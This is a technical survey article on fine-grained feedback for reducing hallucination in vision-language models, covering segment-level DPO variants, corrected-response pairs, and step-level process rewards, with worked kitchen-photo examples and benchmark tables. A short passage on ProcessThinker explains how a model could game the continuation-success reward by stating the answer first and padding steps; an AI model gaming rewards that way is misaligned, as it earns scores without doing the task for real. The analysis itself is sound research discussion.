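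A segment is accurate if the objects it mentions exist and their properties and relations match the picture, and inaccurate if they don't. The third label, analysis, covers interpretation that can't be checked against the picture, such as a remark about the vibrancy of urban life. Implausible analysis counts as inaccurate. Annotators could choose "unsure" as a last resort, and any words they skipped count as accurate in the dataset.

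In the kitchen description, an annotator would mark "a cat sleeps in the corner" as inaccurate and the other clauses as accurate. If the description ended by calling this a peaceful start to the day, the annotator would mark that part as analysis.

Nobody wrote a better version of the inaccurate segments, so there are no pairs and ordinary DPO can't use the labels. Gunjal and colleagues therefore changed the loss. Let $s$ be a segment and $x_s$ everything that comes before it: the image, the prompt and the description so far. The log-ratio for the segment alone is

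$$d(s) = \log \pi_\theta(s \mid x_s) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid x_s)$$

and their loss, fine-grained DPO or FDPO, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FDPO}} = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, d(s)\big) & \text{if } s \text{ is accurate} \\ -\log \sigma\big(-\beta\, d(s)\big) & \text{if } s \text{ is inaccurate} \end{cases}$$

Training raises the probability of each accurate segment and lowers the probability of each inaccurate one. In the main version, analysis contributes nothing.

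This looks like DPO with one half missing, and the missing half did some work. In DPO, both responses answer the same prompt, so subtracting one reward from the other removes the normalising term $Z(x)$. FDPO has nothing to subtract. By the same derivation, the reward of a single segment is

$$r(x_s, s) = \beta\, d(s) + \beta \log Z(x_s)$$

so the quantity inside the FDPO loss is

$$\beta\, d(s) = r(x_s, s) - \beta \log Z(x_s), \qquad Z(x_s) = \sum_{s'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(s' \mid x_s)\, \exp\!\big(r(x_s, s')/\beta\big)$$

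The term $\beta \log Z(x_s)$ is a kind of average reward over everything the reference model might have written at that point, tilted towards the best continuations. The loss therefore compares each segment with a hidden benchmark that changes with the context. At the start of the kitchen description, almost anything the model is likely to write is true, so the benchmark is high. "A woman stands at a kitchen counter" is no better than average there, but FDPO raises its probability anyway. In a dim corner of the photograph, where the model mostly gets things wrong, a wrong description may be about average, but FDPO lowers its probability anyway. Both changes are in a sensible direction, but their size no longer follows from the penalised-reward problem that DPO solves.

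Because the label gives no alternative, training can make "a cat sleeps in the corner" less likely without specifying what should replace it. The probability goes to whatever else was already likely at that point, which could be "two cups sit by the sink" or "a dog sleeps in the corner". This is Yu and colleagues' main objection to the method.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a second version of InstructBLIP to avoid analysis as well as inaccurate segments. InstructBLIP often ends a description with a sentence of analysis, so making that sentence less likely made the model more likely to keep writing. The team suspects that it then ran out of true things to describe. With the usual random sampling of words, people judged 58% of this version's content truthful, compared with 75% for the version whose training ignored analysis.

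The main version raised the share of truthful words, not counting analysis, from 71% to 83% when the model always chose its most likely next word. Annotators measured this on descriptions of 50 new photographs. The paper's abstract reports the same change as a 41% reduction in errors, which fell from 29% of words to 17%. A model can also improve this per-word rate by adding safe, true statements. Gunjal and colleagues noticed that the new descriptions were slightly more generic, but they did not measure coverage, so they could not show how much detail was lost.

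#### Choosing among 64 descriptions

The marks can also train a reward model that scores finished descriptions. Gunjal and colleagues had InstructBLIP write 64 descriptions of each photograph and kept the one with the best score. This raised the truthful share to 87%, which is the 55% reduction in hallucination given in the abstract. Keeping the lowest-scoring description instead gave 53%, so the score clearly tracked truthfulness. The same reward model also worked on mPLUG-Owl's output, where choosing the best of 16 raised the truthful share from 48% to 71%. The drawback is that the model must write 16 or 64 descriptions to deliver one.

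For this selection, the team had to use a reward model that scored whole sentences. They had also trained one that scored the annotators' segments, and it was better at telling accurate from inaccurate text (83.9% correct, compared with 79.2% for sentences). But in that test, the human annotation supplied the segment boundaries. A newly written description has no marked segments, and the reward model could not locate them, whereas a program can find sentences by their full stops.

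The sentence model also needed a separate class for analysis. A version with only accurate and inaccurate classes gave analysis very high scores, so it would have favoured descriptions full of general comment.

Moving up to sentences lost little detail, because few sentences in M-HalDetect were only partly inaccurate. Wu and colleagues also recorded factual errors by the sentence, because their annotators seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained one. For at least some kinds of text, then, people may not be able to mark errors consistently at the level of phrases.

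Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TLDR*, avoided the need for boundaries by training a reward model to label every token as good or bad. To make the training data, they had a language model make one small change to each of a set of correct descriptions, such as turning a yellow object blue, and counted the changed tokens as bad. Their larger reward model labelled 98.9% of tokens correctly, but more than 95% of the tokens were good to begin with. Its average precision for the bad tokens was 46, where a perfect ranking scores 100. GPT-4o, prompted to do the same job, reached 20. The larger reward model was right 88% of the time about whether a response contained any error, so its main weakness was finding the wrong words. GPT-4o was right about whole responses only 53% of the time, little better than guessing.

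### RLHF-V: rewriting only what is wrong

Unlike in M-HalDetect, annotators in *RLHF-V* replace each wrong segment with a correct one, leaving the rest of the response unchanged. A model called Muffin wrote responses to about 1,400 prompts. The corrected responses averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 rewritten segments.

Each correction yields a pair, with the original response rejected and the edited one preferred. Both answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels again.

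An edited response also stays close to what the model could have written. Yu and colleagues tried targets less like the model's own writing, fine-tuning their finished model on 1,200 long descriptions from GPT-4V. The model then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, but the share of its responses with a hallucination on MHumanEval rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. It had picked up GPT-4V's level of detail without the visual ability to support it. This was supervised training, not preference training, but the result is a good reason to be wary of using the best available description as the target.

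But the corrected text is still not the model's own. In *P²-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) object that existing preference pairs are off-policy, meaning the model being trained did not write them, and that many don't address how the model processes the image. Their method has the model generate its own pairs.

#### What the weight of five does

Yu and colleagues' loss is called dense DPO, or DDPO. It has the same form as DPO but replaces the log-probability of a response with a weighted average over its tokens:

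$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma |y_c|$$

Here $y_u$ are the unchanged tokens, $y_c$ are the tokens in corrected segments, and $\gamma$ is 5. Dividing by $N$ stops responses from getting larger scores just for being longer.

If a fraction $f$ of the tokens belong to corrected segments, those tokens carry this share of the total weight:

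$$\frac{\gamma f}{1 - f + \gamma f}$$

The kitchen description has 36 words. Counting each word as one token, the share depends on how much the annotator rewrites:

| What the annotator changes | Share of the weight if all words count equally | Share with $\gamma = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| "cat sleeps" (2 words) | 6% | 23% |
| The whole cat clause (6 words) | 17% | 50% |

The share grows by less than a factor of five because the corrected words also increase $N$.

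Suppose the corner actually contains a stool, and the annotator changes "a cat sleeps in the corner" to "a stool stands in the corner". In the resulting pair, the gradients of the 20 identical words before the change cancel, as in plain DPO, which leaves the two changed words and the 14 words after them. The changed words have 2/16, or 12.5%, of the weight on these 16 words in plain DPO, and 10/24, or about 42%, with $\gamma = 5$. For a pair like this one, the higher $\gamma$ mostly shifts weight from the words after the error to the error itself.

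If the annotator only deletes the cat clause, the shared opening no longer cancels. The preferred response has 30 words, none of them corrected, so $N$ is 30. For the original, $N$ is 30 + 5 × 6 = 60. Each word of the opening therefore weighs 1/30 in the preferred response and 1/60 in the rejected one, so training makes the opening somewhat more likely. This is harmless as long as the opening is correct, but the annotator didn't ask for it.

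#### Results, including helpfulness

The table compares Muffin with the model after the full *RLHF-V* recipe. Error rates are percentages of responses, and the last four rows are scores from GPT-4.

| Measure | Muffin | RLHF-V | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench: an invented object | 50.5 | 12.2 | 13.6 |
| MHumanEval: any hallucination | 74.7 | 55.5 | 45.9 |
| MHumanEval: wrong objects | 33.6 | 21.9 | 22.6 |
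| MHumanEval: wrong positions | 16.4 | 7.5 | 12.3 |
| MHumanEval: wrong numbers | 26.0 | 14.4 | 11.0 |
| MMHal-Bench: informativeness | 33.4 | 40.0 | 47.6 |
| LLaVA-Bench: conversation | 89.3 | 93.1 | 96.0 |
| LLaVA-Bench: detailed description | 79.7 | 75.3 | 102.5 |
| LLaVA-Bench: complex reasoning | 97.7 | 91.6 | 106.7 |

These are large improvements from 1,400 prompts and less than an hour of training on eight A100 processors. They extend to errors about positions and numbers, which many object-based methods don't address. The 34.8% reduction in the paper's abstract applies only to wrong objects on MHumanEval. The rate for errors of every kind fell by about a quarter, and half of that drop came from supervised training on short questions, before any training on corrections. Plain DPO on the same pairs brought the rate nearly as low, to 57.5%.

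Yu and colleagues describe the model's helpfulness as comparable to Muffin's. That is fair on average, but scores rose for conversation and informativeness and fell for detailed description and complex reasoning. LLaVA-Bench has only 30 questions for each ability, so the drops of four and six points could be chance. They could also mean that the model says less. GPT-4V mentioned 2.1 times as many objects per response as the model did, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to GPT-4V's higher image resolution and stronger language model.

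They also tested whether the corrections made the model less likely to hallucinate objects typical of a scene. For living rooms, kitchens, bathrooms and streets, they took the ten most common objects in each and compared how often a model hallucinated them in that scene and across all the test images. On average, the rate was higher in the matching scene by 9.2 percentage points for LLaVA 1.5, 5.0 for GPT-4V and only 1.7 for RLHF-V. They conclude that RLHF-V is the least prone to this error.

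Although RLHF-V's gap is smaller, its error rate rose by about the same proportion as LLaVA 1.5's. In the matching scene, RLHF-V's average rate rose from about 3.9% to 5.6% and LLaVA 1.5's from about 21.8% to 31.0%, both increases of a little over 40%. The more important result is that RLHF-V invents these objects far less often, whether or not the scene matches.

### Replacing the annotators

People have to read every response closely to correct it, so several teams handed the marking to models.

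*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) automates the *RLHF-V* procedure. A trained detector goes through a description sentence by sentence and looks for errors, and a second model rewrites the faulty sentences. The original and the rewrite become a pair. The new element is a severity score from 1 to 3, on the reasoning that inventing a person is worse than getting the shade of a curtain wrong. The method is called hallucination severity-aware DPO, or HSA-DPO, and it uses the severity $s$ to weight the rejected response:

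$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HSA-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w) - s\, d(y_l)\,]\big)$$

A severe error therefore produces a stronger push away from the rejected response. But the weight applies to the whole response, even though the detector identified which sentence was wrong. The weight also disturbs the cancellation that makes edited pairs attractive. With $s = 3$, each word of the shared opening gets a push of +1 from the preferred response and −3 from the rejected one. The net push of −2 makes "a woman stands at a kitchen counter" less likely, even though it is true. If the model being trained wrote the original descriptions, these pushes should largely offset each other over many examples, but they add noise that plain DPO on the same pairs would avoid.

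The results are still strong. For LLaVA 1.5, the share of responses with an invented object fell from 46.3% to 5.3% on Object HalBench, and the share with any hallucination fell from 36.4% to 13.4% on AMBER. Coverage on AMBER also fell, from 51.0% to 47.3% of the listed objects, so some of the improvement came with less complete descriptions. The method did little to reduce errors in the relations between objects.

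*FGAIF* (Jing and Du, 2024) uses reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs. ChatGPT breaks each part of a sentence into small facts of three kinds: that an object exists, that it has some attribute, or that two objects are related in some way. LLaVA 1.5 then checks each fact against the image. As in *RLAIF-V*, the method relies on short checks being easier than long descriptions. If any fact of a given kind fails, that part of the sentence gets an error label for that kind.

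Jing and Du train three reward models on these labels, one for each kind of error. During PPO, the reward arrives at the last token of each part:

$$r_t = -\sum_{l \,\in\, \{\text{object, attribute, relation}\}} w_l\, e_l^{(k)} \quad \text{if } t \text{ is the last token of part } k, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The term $e_l^{(k)}$ is the reward model's error signal for kind $l$ in part $k$, and $w_l$ is the weight developers give that kind. In the kitchen description, the penalty for the cat is applied at the word "corner". PPO passes some of it back to earlier words, but the cups and the daylight come later, so it doesn't affect them. With a single reward at the end, they would also be penalized until the value model had learned to distinguish them from the cat.

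The final model beat LLaVA-RLHF, which has the same base model, on nearly every measure. How much of the gain came from the finer reward is clearer from the versions that Jing and Du trained for comparison:

| Version | CHAIR$_s$ | MMHal-Bench: hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 22.0% | 76% |
| FGAIF's recipe without reinforcement learning | 7.0% | 67% |
| With one reward for the whole response | 7.0% | 60% |
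| With three rewards for parts of sentences | 6.2% | 36% |

Most of the drop in invented objects on CHAIR happened without reinforcement learning. Average answer length also fell from 216 to 60, and Jing and Du note that CHAIR favours short answers.

The main evidence for the finer reward is in the last column. The rate was 60% with the single reward and 36% with the finer one, a difference of about 23 of the 96 questions. That is too large to put down to chance, although GPT-4 graded the answers without seeing the images. The experiment changed two things at once, because the finer reward both separated the kinds of error and located them, while the single reward did neither. Dropping only the object reward raised the rate from 36% to 56%, nearly as high as with the single reward. Dropping the attribute or relation reward raised it to about 45%. Separating the kinds of error may therefore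 account for much of the benefit, and a reward model could do that without locating the errors.

### Faults with no words to mark

The four methods keep different parts of what the labeller knew:

| Method | Does the loss use the error's location? | Is there a correct alternative? | Does the loss use anything else? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDPO | Yes, by segment | No | No |
| DDPO | Yes, by token | Yes | No |
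| HSA-DPO | Only through the edit | Yes | Severity |
| FGAIF | Yes, by part of a sentence | No | Kind of error |

Even fine-grained feedback can miss differences between errors. DDPO gives a wrong colour and an invented person the same weight per word. FGAIF gives part of a sentence the same label whether it contains one invented object or two.

Omissions, such as the unmentioned knife on the counter, are a larger gap. They leave no wrong words to mark, so none of these methods would penalise them. An annotator or a rewriting model could add a sentence about the knife, but in *RLHF-V* and HSA-DPO they are only told to correct hallucinations. FGAIF's formula penalises errors but gives no bonus for correct facts, so ending a description early can avoid penalties and never lowers the score. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) treats the loss of object coverage after preference training as a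 problem to fix.

In the best-known early system for span-level feedback, built by Wu and colleagues, workers could mark irrelevant text and false statements inside an answer but could report missing information only for the answer as a whole. One of the system's three reward models scored completeness from comparisons of whole answers. When the team removed that model, the answers stayed concise and factual but left out relevant information, and the completeness score fell from 0.27 to 0.12.

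A single misreading can also cause errors throughout a response. Suppose the model wrongly identifies the room in the photograph as a restaurant kitchen, then mentions the chef, the orders and the staff entrance. If an annotator marks only the first mistake, the others appear to be correct. Marking all of them counts one misreading as four errors. Rewriting handles this case better than marking, but a thorough rewrite changes so many words that the result is close to an ordinary preference pair, with the bias and noise that editing was meant to avoid.

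None of the four methods can correct misplaced emphasis. If a pan on the stove is on fire, a description might spend five accurate clauses on the tiles, the curtains and the light before mentioning the flames. Because the description contains no errors, *RLHF-V* and HSA-DPO produce no preference pair and FGAIF gives no penalty. FDPO would make all five clauses more likely.

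## The case for judging each reasoning step

Marking wrong words works well for descriptions, where most clauses don't depend on the others. It works less well for answers reached by reasoning, and training for those often rewards only the final answer. Suppose someone shows a model the kitchen photograph and asks whether there are enough cups for the woman and one guest. The model counts four cups, though the photograph shows two, and answers yes. Because the answer is right, rewarding it makes the model more likely to say both "four cups" and "yes".

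A model can also answer correctly without using the image. Asked what the woman is slicing the bread with, it can reply "a knife" because people usually slice bread with knives. Rewarding that answer reinforces guessing from what is typical, which fails when the image shows something unusual. In *PaLMR*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) call right answers reached through misread images "process hallucinations" and argue that rewards for final answers do not penalize them.

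Conversely, a model may read everything correctly but make a mistake in the final sum, and a reward for the answer then penalizes every correct step before the mistake. Wu, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProcessThinker* that such a reward can't distinguish a small late mistake from an attempt that was wrong from the start. If every response in a GRPO group is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

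### What a step is worth

If an image shows no cat, the statement "A cat sleeps in the corner" is false whatever the model writes next. A reasoning step also affects the later steps that build on it, so its value depends on more than whether it is true. For example, a remark about the daylight can be true but useless in an answer about cups, and a false step can be harmless if the model corrects it in time.

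So a labeller can ask whether a step is true or whether it helps, and these are different questions. The second has a standard mathematical form. Let $V_i$ be the chance that the model reaches the right answer if it carries on from its first $i$ steps:

$$V_i = P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{image, question}, s_1, \dots, s_i)$$

This is the value of the partial solution. The advantage of step $i$ is the change it makes, $A_i = V_i - V_{i-1}$.

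The two measures give different results for the question about the guest. "There are four cups" is false, but from there the model will nearly always conclude that there are enough, so the value of the partial solution is close to 1. Labelling steps by value would reward the misreading, just as rewarding the answer does. Catching misread images with step-level feedback therefore requires labels made by looking at the image.

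### Human marks, judge models and repeated continuation

People can grade each reasoning step directly, as Lightman and colleagues had them do for text-only mathematics. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the resulting improvement over outcome supervision at about 8%.

In *VisualPRM*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) present VisualProcessBench, a test set of 2,866 visual reasoning solutions with 26,950 marked steps, of which 29% are incorrect. They hired 13 people with at least a university degree to mark the steps over three days. The annotators saw the image, the question, the correct answer and a leading model's solution, and marked each step as correct, incorrect or neutral. Neutral steps contain no reasoning or add no information. The team reviewed about a tenth of each batch and sent back batches with mistakes.

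At about $37 per person per day, the labels cost roughly $1,440, or five cents a step. That is cheap for a test set, but two million labels at the same rate would cost over $100,000.

A judge model is the obvious replacement, but the ones Wang and colleagues tested judged steps poorly. They scored each judge by macro F1, which averages the F1 for correct steps and the F1 for incorrect ones, so a judge gains little by approving everything. Random guessing scores 50. InternVL2.5-8B scored 48.0, with 76.8 on correct steps and only 19.2 on incorrect ones, because it seldom called a step wrong. GPT-4o scored 60.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 62.3. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but the result matters for the step scorers that people built on them.

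The third method needs only a checkable final answer. A model completes a solution many times from the end of step $i$, and the fraction of completions that reach the right answer is used as an estimate of $V_i$. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) trained a text-only scorer to predict these fractions, whereas human labels are only 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues applied the idea to images with 16 completions per step, and counted a step as correct if at least one reached the right answer.

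For example, suppose a model is asked how many cups and people there are altogether, and the right answer is three. The model succeeds in 10 of 16 attempts from the question alone.

| Step | Successes out of 16 | Change in success rate | Label if one success is enough | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is one woman. | 12 | +0.13 | correct | correct |
| Three cups stand by the sink. | 3 | −0.56 | correct | incorrect |
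| Looking again, there are only two cups. | 15 | +0.75 | correct | correct |
| One plus two makes three. | 16 | +0.06 | correct | correct |

The second step is false, but three continuations corrected the mistake, so the one-success rule accepts the step. The error is easy to detect from the change in the success rate.

With 16 continuations, the standard error of a success rate $\hat V$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat V(1-\hat V)}{16}}$$

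which is about 0.10 for 3 out of 16 and 0.125 at its largest, when half succeed. The difference between two rates is noisier, with a standard error of up to 0.18. The drop of 0.56 is far outside that range. The rise of 0.13 after the first step is well inside it, so nobody could tell from these samples whether that step helped.

The one-success rule also mislabels some good steps on hard problems. If each continuation from a good step has a 5% chance of success, all 16 fail with probability $0.95^{16}$, or 44%, and the rule labels the step "incorrect".

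An item from the training data shows that these scores reflect more than the quality of the reasoning. The question asks for the date in a letter, which contains "11/20". The first step of the solution says only that it will follow some steps. It contains no reasoning, but it was labeled "correct" because 1 of 16 continuations from it succeeded. After the step that finds "11/20" in the letter, 9 of 16 succeeded. The last step gives 11/20 as the final answer and scored 0, so the answer checker was evidently using a different reference answer. Any errors in the checker carry over to the step labels.

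### Using step scores to choose an answer

A step scorer can help without further training of the answering model. In best-of-N selection, the model generates N answers and the scorer picks the best one, as Gunjal and colleagues' reward model did with descriptions of photographs.

Wang and colleagues built their scorer, VisualPRM, for this purpose. They sampled four solutions per question from InternVL2.5 models and split each into at most 12 steps. This produced about 400,000 solutions with two million steps in total, and so roughly 32 million continuations. About 10% of the steps were incorrect under the one-success rule. The share is much higher in the human-marked test set, but that set has different questions, and its solutions come from different models.

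They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict whether each step was correct, making the prediction right after that step. An answer's score is the average predicted probability that its steps are correct. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight candidate answers raised the average over seven reasoning benchmarks for every model they tried, from 32.8 to 41.2 for InternVL2.5-8B, from 41.4 to 45.1 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 46.0 to 51.9 for InternVL2.5-78B.

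Most of that gain didn't need step labels. Wang and colleagues also trained an outcome reward model, which gives one score to the whole solution, on nearly the same data. The simplest alternative is self-consistency, which picks the most common answer. For InternVL2.5-8B the averages were:

| How the answer is chosen | 8 candidates | 128 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| No selection (one answer) | 32.8 | 32.8 |
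| Most common answer | 38.8 | 40.9 |
| Outcome reward model | 39.7 | 39.7 |
| Process reward model | 41.2 | 44.0 |

With eight candidates, the outcome model accounts for 6.9 of the 8.4 points gained, and step scores add the other 1.5. With 128 candidates, step scores add 4.3 points, and the outcome model has stopped improving by then. The pattern was similar for a second model, MiniCPM-V2.6, with gaps of 1.7 and 2.2 points. This is good evidence that step labels help in selection, because the two reward models share their data and differ mainly in the labels.

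Labelling choices also affected the results. A stricter rule for calling a step correct made them slightly worse. Predicting whether each step raised or lowered the success rate made them worse still, scoring 37.4 against 41.1 in best-of-8 selection. Wang and colleagues attribute this to noisy labels, which is consistent with the larger sampling error of a difference between two estimated success rates.

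VisualPRM scored 62.0 on VisualProcessBench, level with Gemini 2.0 Flash, but still missed many errors. *VRPRM* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2025), a successor that reasons before it grades, scored 69.2 with about 45,000 training examples, compared with VisualPRM's 400,000.

#### When the scorer has no training on steps

Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025) found much less benefit in *ViLBench*. GPT-4o wrote the candidate answers, and seven general models without special training rated either every step or only the outcome from 1 to 5.

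Outcome scoring was better on four of the five benchmarks, by 0.3 points on average. Step scoring was better by 1.7 points on RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday scenes. Averaging only the last two steps' scores beat outcome scoring by about half a point on the two benchmarks where the team tried it. Better models weren't reliably better at grading steps, and GPT-4o did badly because it tended to overrate everything.

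The results on MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams, are the most awkward for the case for steps:

| Accuracy on MathVerse | Mostly textual questions | Mostly visual questions |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 58.9 | 51.0 |
| Chosen by outcome scores | 62.2 | 49.0 |
| Chosen by step scores | 62.0 | 48.9 |

Both kinds of score helped on questions that depend on the text but hurt on questions that depend on the picture. The main argument for judging steps in visual reasoning is that it should catch misread pictures, but these judges were no better at catching them when they scored each step.

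Tu and colleagues also released a set of 600 questions on which step scores beat outcome scores by 1.4 points on average. But they chose the questions where step scoring had the largest lead, so the 1.4 points partly reflect that selection. Even on this set, step and outcome scores did equally well for answers written by OpenAI's o1.

The two studies are compatible. VisualPRM was trained on two million step labels, while Tu and colleagues only prompted their judges, so the benefit of judging each step seems to depend on training the scorer for the task.

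### Training the model on step scores

Step scores are harder to use as a training reward than for selecting answers. The model stays fixed during selection, but training pushes it towards whatever answers raise the score, including answers whose scores are too high.

Four methods from 2026 each replace a separately trained step scorer with a different check. Wu and colleagues use the success rate of continuations. *StructReward* (Li, Sun and Zhao, 2026) compares each step with approved steps from an existing dataset. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each step raises the model's own probability of the right answer, called stepwise marginal information gain. PaLMR uses a judge to compare the reasoning with a list of facts about the image.

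Three of the four papers report results for ordinary GRPO with a reward for the final answer. The averages below cover different benchmarks, so they can be compared only within each row.

| Method | Model trained | Outcome reward only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessThinker | Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Marginal information gain | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.2 | 59.0 |
| Marginal information gain | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.7 | 65.5 |
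| PaLMR | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.1 | 63.7 |
| PaLMR | Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.2 | 70.3 |

The gains are mostly around two points. It is unclear how much of each gain comes from judging steps, because all four methods end up with a single process score for each response, which GRPO applies equally to all the reasoning.

#### Continuation success as the reward

Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 19,000 solutions with marked steps, which taught it the format but lowered its average from 56.3 to 53.8. They then ran GRPO on 1,250 prompts with four responses each. For each of the first six steps in a response, the model wrote four continuations, and the reward was the average success rate:

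$$R_{\text{proc}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \hat V_i \qquad (K \le 6)$$

In the worked example, this gives (0.75 + 0.19 + 0.94 + 1.00) / 4 = 0.72. With four continuations instead of 16, the standard error of each rate can reach 0.25, though averaging over the steps reduces the noise.

On four video reasoning benchmarks, the process reward alone averaged 59.7 and the outcome reward alone averaged 57.6. An equal mixture of the two averaged 57.9. It is odd that giving the process reward half the weight produced so little of its benefit. Each setting has only one result, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

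The comparison also isn't matched for compute. Four responses with six steps each and four continuations per step require up to 96 extra generations per prompt. Using that compute for more responses per group would also have given the outcome reward a better signal, but Wu and colleagues didn't test this. They acknowledge that the continuations can cancel out the savings from using less data.

A model could also learn to exploit the formula. If it states the right total in its first step and spends the rest of the response justifying it, nearly every continuation will succeed, and the average will be close to 1. A response that works towards the same answer before stating it scores lower. Adding steps that restate a solved problem also raises the average, up to the six-step limit. Wu and colleagues cap the bonus for using more steps and penalise responses with an average below 0.5, but neither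 measure addresses a correct answer given too early.

#### Matching approved steps

StructReward avoids the continuations by reusing the VisualPRM data. For each training problem, Li and colleagues keep the steps of one reference solution that the dataset labels correct. The model has to put a short result, such as a number or an expression, at the end of every step. A program then looks for each result in the reference, in order, and $R_{\text{rule}}$ is the share of the model's steps that match. Leaving out the separate reward for correct formatting, which is worth 0.1, the total is

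$$R = 0.25\,R_{\text{right}} + 0.75\,R_{\text{right}}\,R_{\text{rule}}\,(1 + 0.15\,R_{\text{cons}})$$

$R_{\text{right}}$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{cons}}$ is 1 if the final answer agrees with the last step. A wrong answer therefore gets no reward, however good its steps are. A right answer gets 0.25 if no step matches and about 1.11 if every step does.

This check is quick and consistent, but it penalises valid steps that differ from the reference. If the reference finds the area of a shape by adding two triangles and the model subtracts a corner from a rectangle, the model gets little credit for its steps. Li and colleagues acknowledge this. Some of the "validated" reference steps may also be wrong, because the dataset accepts any step from which one continuation in 16 succeeded. The false count of three cups in the worked example could therefore have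 become a reference step.

The full recipe raised the average over four benchmarks by 3.6, 4.1 and 4.4 points for Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Besides the step reward, the recipe included fine-tuning on 5,000 solutions, practice at judging the model's own responses, and practice at finding errors that a stronger model had planted. When Li and colleagues removed either kind of practice, scores fell by about a point. They never ran the recipe with an outcome reward in place of the step reward, so the results don't show whether the step reward helped.

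#### The model's own probability of the right answer

Marginal information gain needs no reference steps and no continuations. After each step, Wang and colleagues calculate the log-probability per token that the model would give the correct answer if it had to answer now. Call this $\ell_k$, with $\ell_0$ for the question alone. A step earns a reward only if it sets a new record:

$$g_k = \max\big(0,\ \ell_k - \max_{j<k} \ell_j\big)$$

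Suppose $\ell$ starts at −2.0 in the cup example, rises to −1.2 after "one woman", falls to −1.9 after the false count, and then rises to −0.5 and −0.1. The rewards are 0.8, 0, 0.7 and 0.4. The correction is rewarded only for the rise above the previous high of −1.2, so a model can't gain extra reward by making a mistake and then fixing it. The rewards add up to the highest value reached minus the starting value, here 1.9. The total would be the same without the false step, so the false step isn't penalized either.

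The calculation is cheap. In a timing test on text, it lengthened each training update by 7%.

For images, Wang and colleagues add a gate. They repeat the calculation with the same question and reasoning but a blank image, and reduce the reward if the right answer is nearly as probable as it was with the real image. If the image makes no difference at all, the response keeps about 38% of its reward for progress and accuracy. However, the gate can also reduce the reward for a response that did use the image. When a model describes what it saw, for example by writing "there are two cups and one woman", the answer is easy to predict from the text even with a blank image.

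The ablations on the 3-billion-parameter model are informative:

| Version | Average over four visual benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Before training | 50.5 |
| Outcome reward only | 54.2 |
| Step reward without outcome reward | 52.1 |
| Step reward, outcome reward and gate | 53.0 |
| The same plus fine-tuning on the model's own correct responses | 59.0 |
| The same as the row above but without the gate | 56.1 |

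Step rewards alone did worse than outcome rewards alone. Adding outcome rewards and the gate still left the model below the outcome-only baseline. The method beat that baseline only once the model also trained directly on its own correct responses, and Wang and colleagues didn't try adding that training to the baseline. The gate looks useful, since removing it from the full method lowered performance by 2.9 points. Each of these results comes from a single run.

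The same experiments include a rare test of assigning credit to particular steps. In a text-only comparison, Wang and colleagues kept the total step reward the same but distributed it among the steps. That version averaged 64.4, compared with 64.9 for the version that spread the reward over all the reasoning. The result doesn't support step-level credit, though the difference is too small to count against it.

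#### Checking the reasoning against the picture

PaLMR tackles misread images most directly. Gemini first writes a structured description of each training image, listing objects, attributes and positions. During training, a language model uses that description to judge whether the new response is more faithful to the image than a reference response. If it isn't, the reward is zero even when the answer is right.

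Li and colleagues chose comparison over direct scoring because their judge was unreliable on reasoning that was only partly correct. When they checked 100 responses to geometry problems, the comparisons matched human judgments more than 88% of the time.

This is the cleanest test of a process reward among the four, because the baseline uses the same 4,700 training examples and differs only in the reward. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the largest gain was on HallusionBench, the test closest to the problem the method addresses, where the score rose from 66.7 with outcome rewards to 70.9 with the process reward. Three other benchmarks improved by 1.1 to 1.6 points, and MathVista fell by 0.3. Treating the visual check as a bonus or as one weighted term in the reward gave similar averages on the remaining benchmarks, so making it a strict condition probably isn't essential.

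On the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, the benefit disappeared. HallusionBench went from 75.3 to 75.2, and the average over five benchmarks rose by 0.1. Li and colleagues explain that the reference data came from the older and weaker Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so comparing the stronger model's output with it no longer helped the judge much. If they are right, a method like this needs new references every time the model improves.

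PaLMR's judge gives one verdict on the whole chain of reasoning, so it doesn't label steps either. The success on HallusionBench therefore supports checking the model's statements about the visual input, but provides little evidence about how finely to divide the reasoning.

### The case for checking only the answer

When a program can verify the answer, an outcome reward takes almost no resources to compute and leaves the model little to exploit. *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes process rewards as finer, but more resource-intensive and more vulnerable to models that learn to score well without reasoning well. Its overview includes 16 reinforcement learning methods for visual reasoning, 12 of which reward only the outcome.

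Even a simple check is inexact. Li and colleagues found that strict answer matching in PaLMR's training rejected "cyan" when the dataset's answer was "blue". Outcome rewards also need a definite answer to check against, and a request to describe the kitchen doesn't have one.

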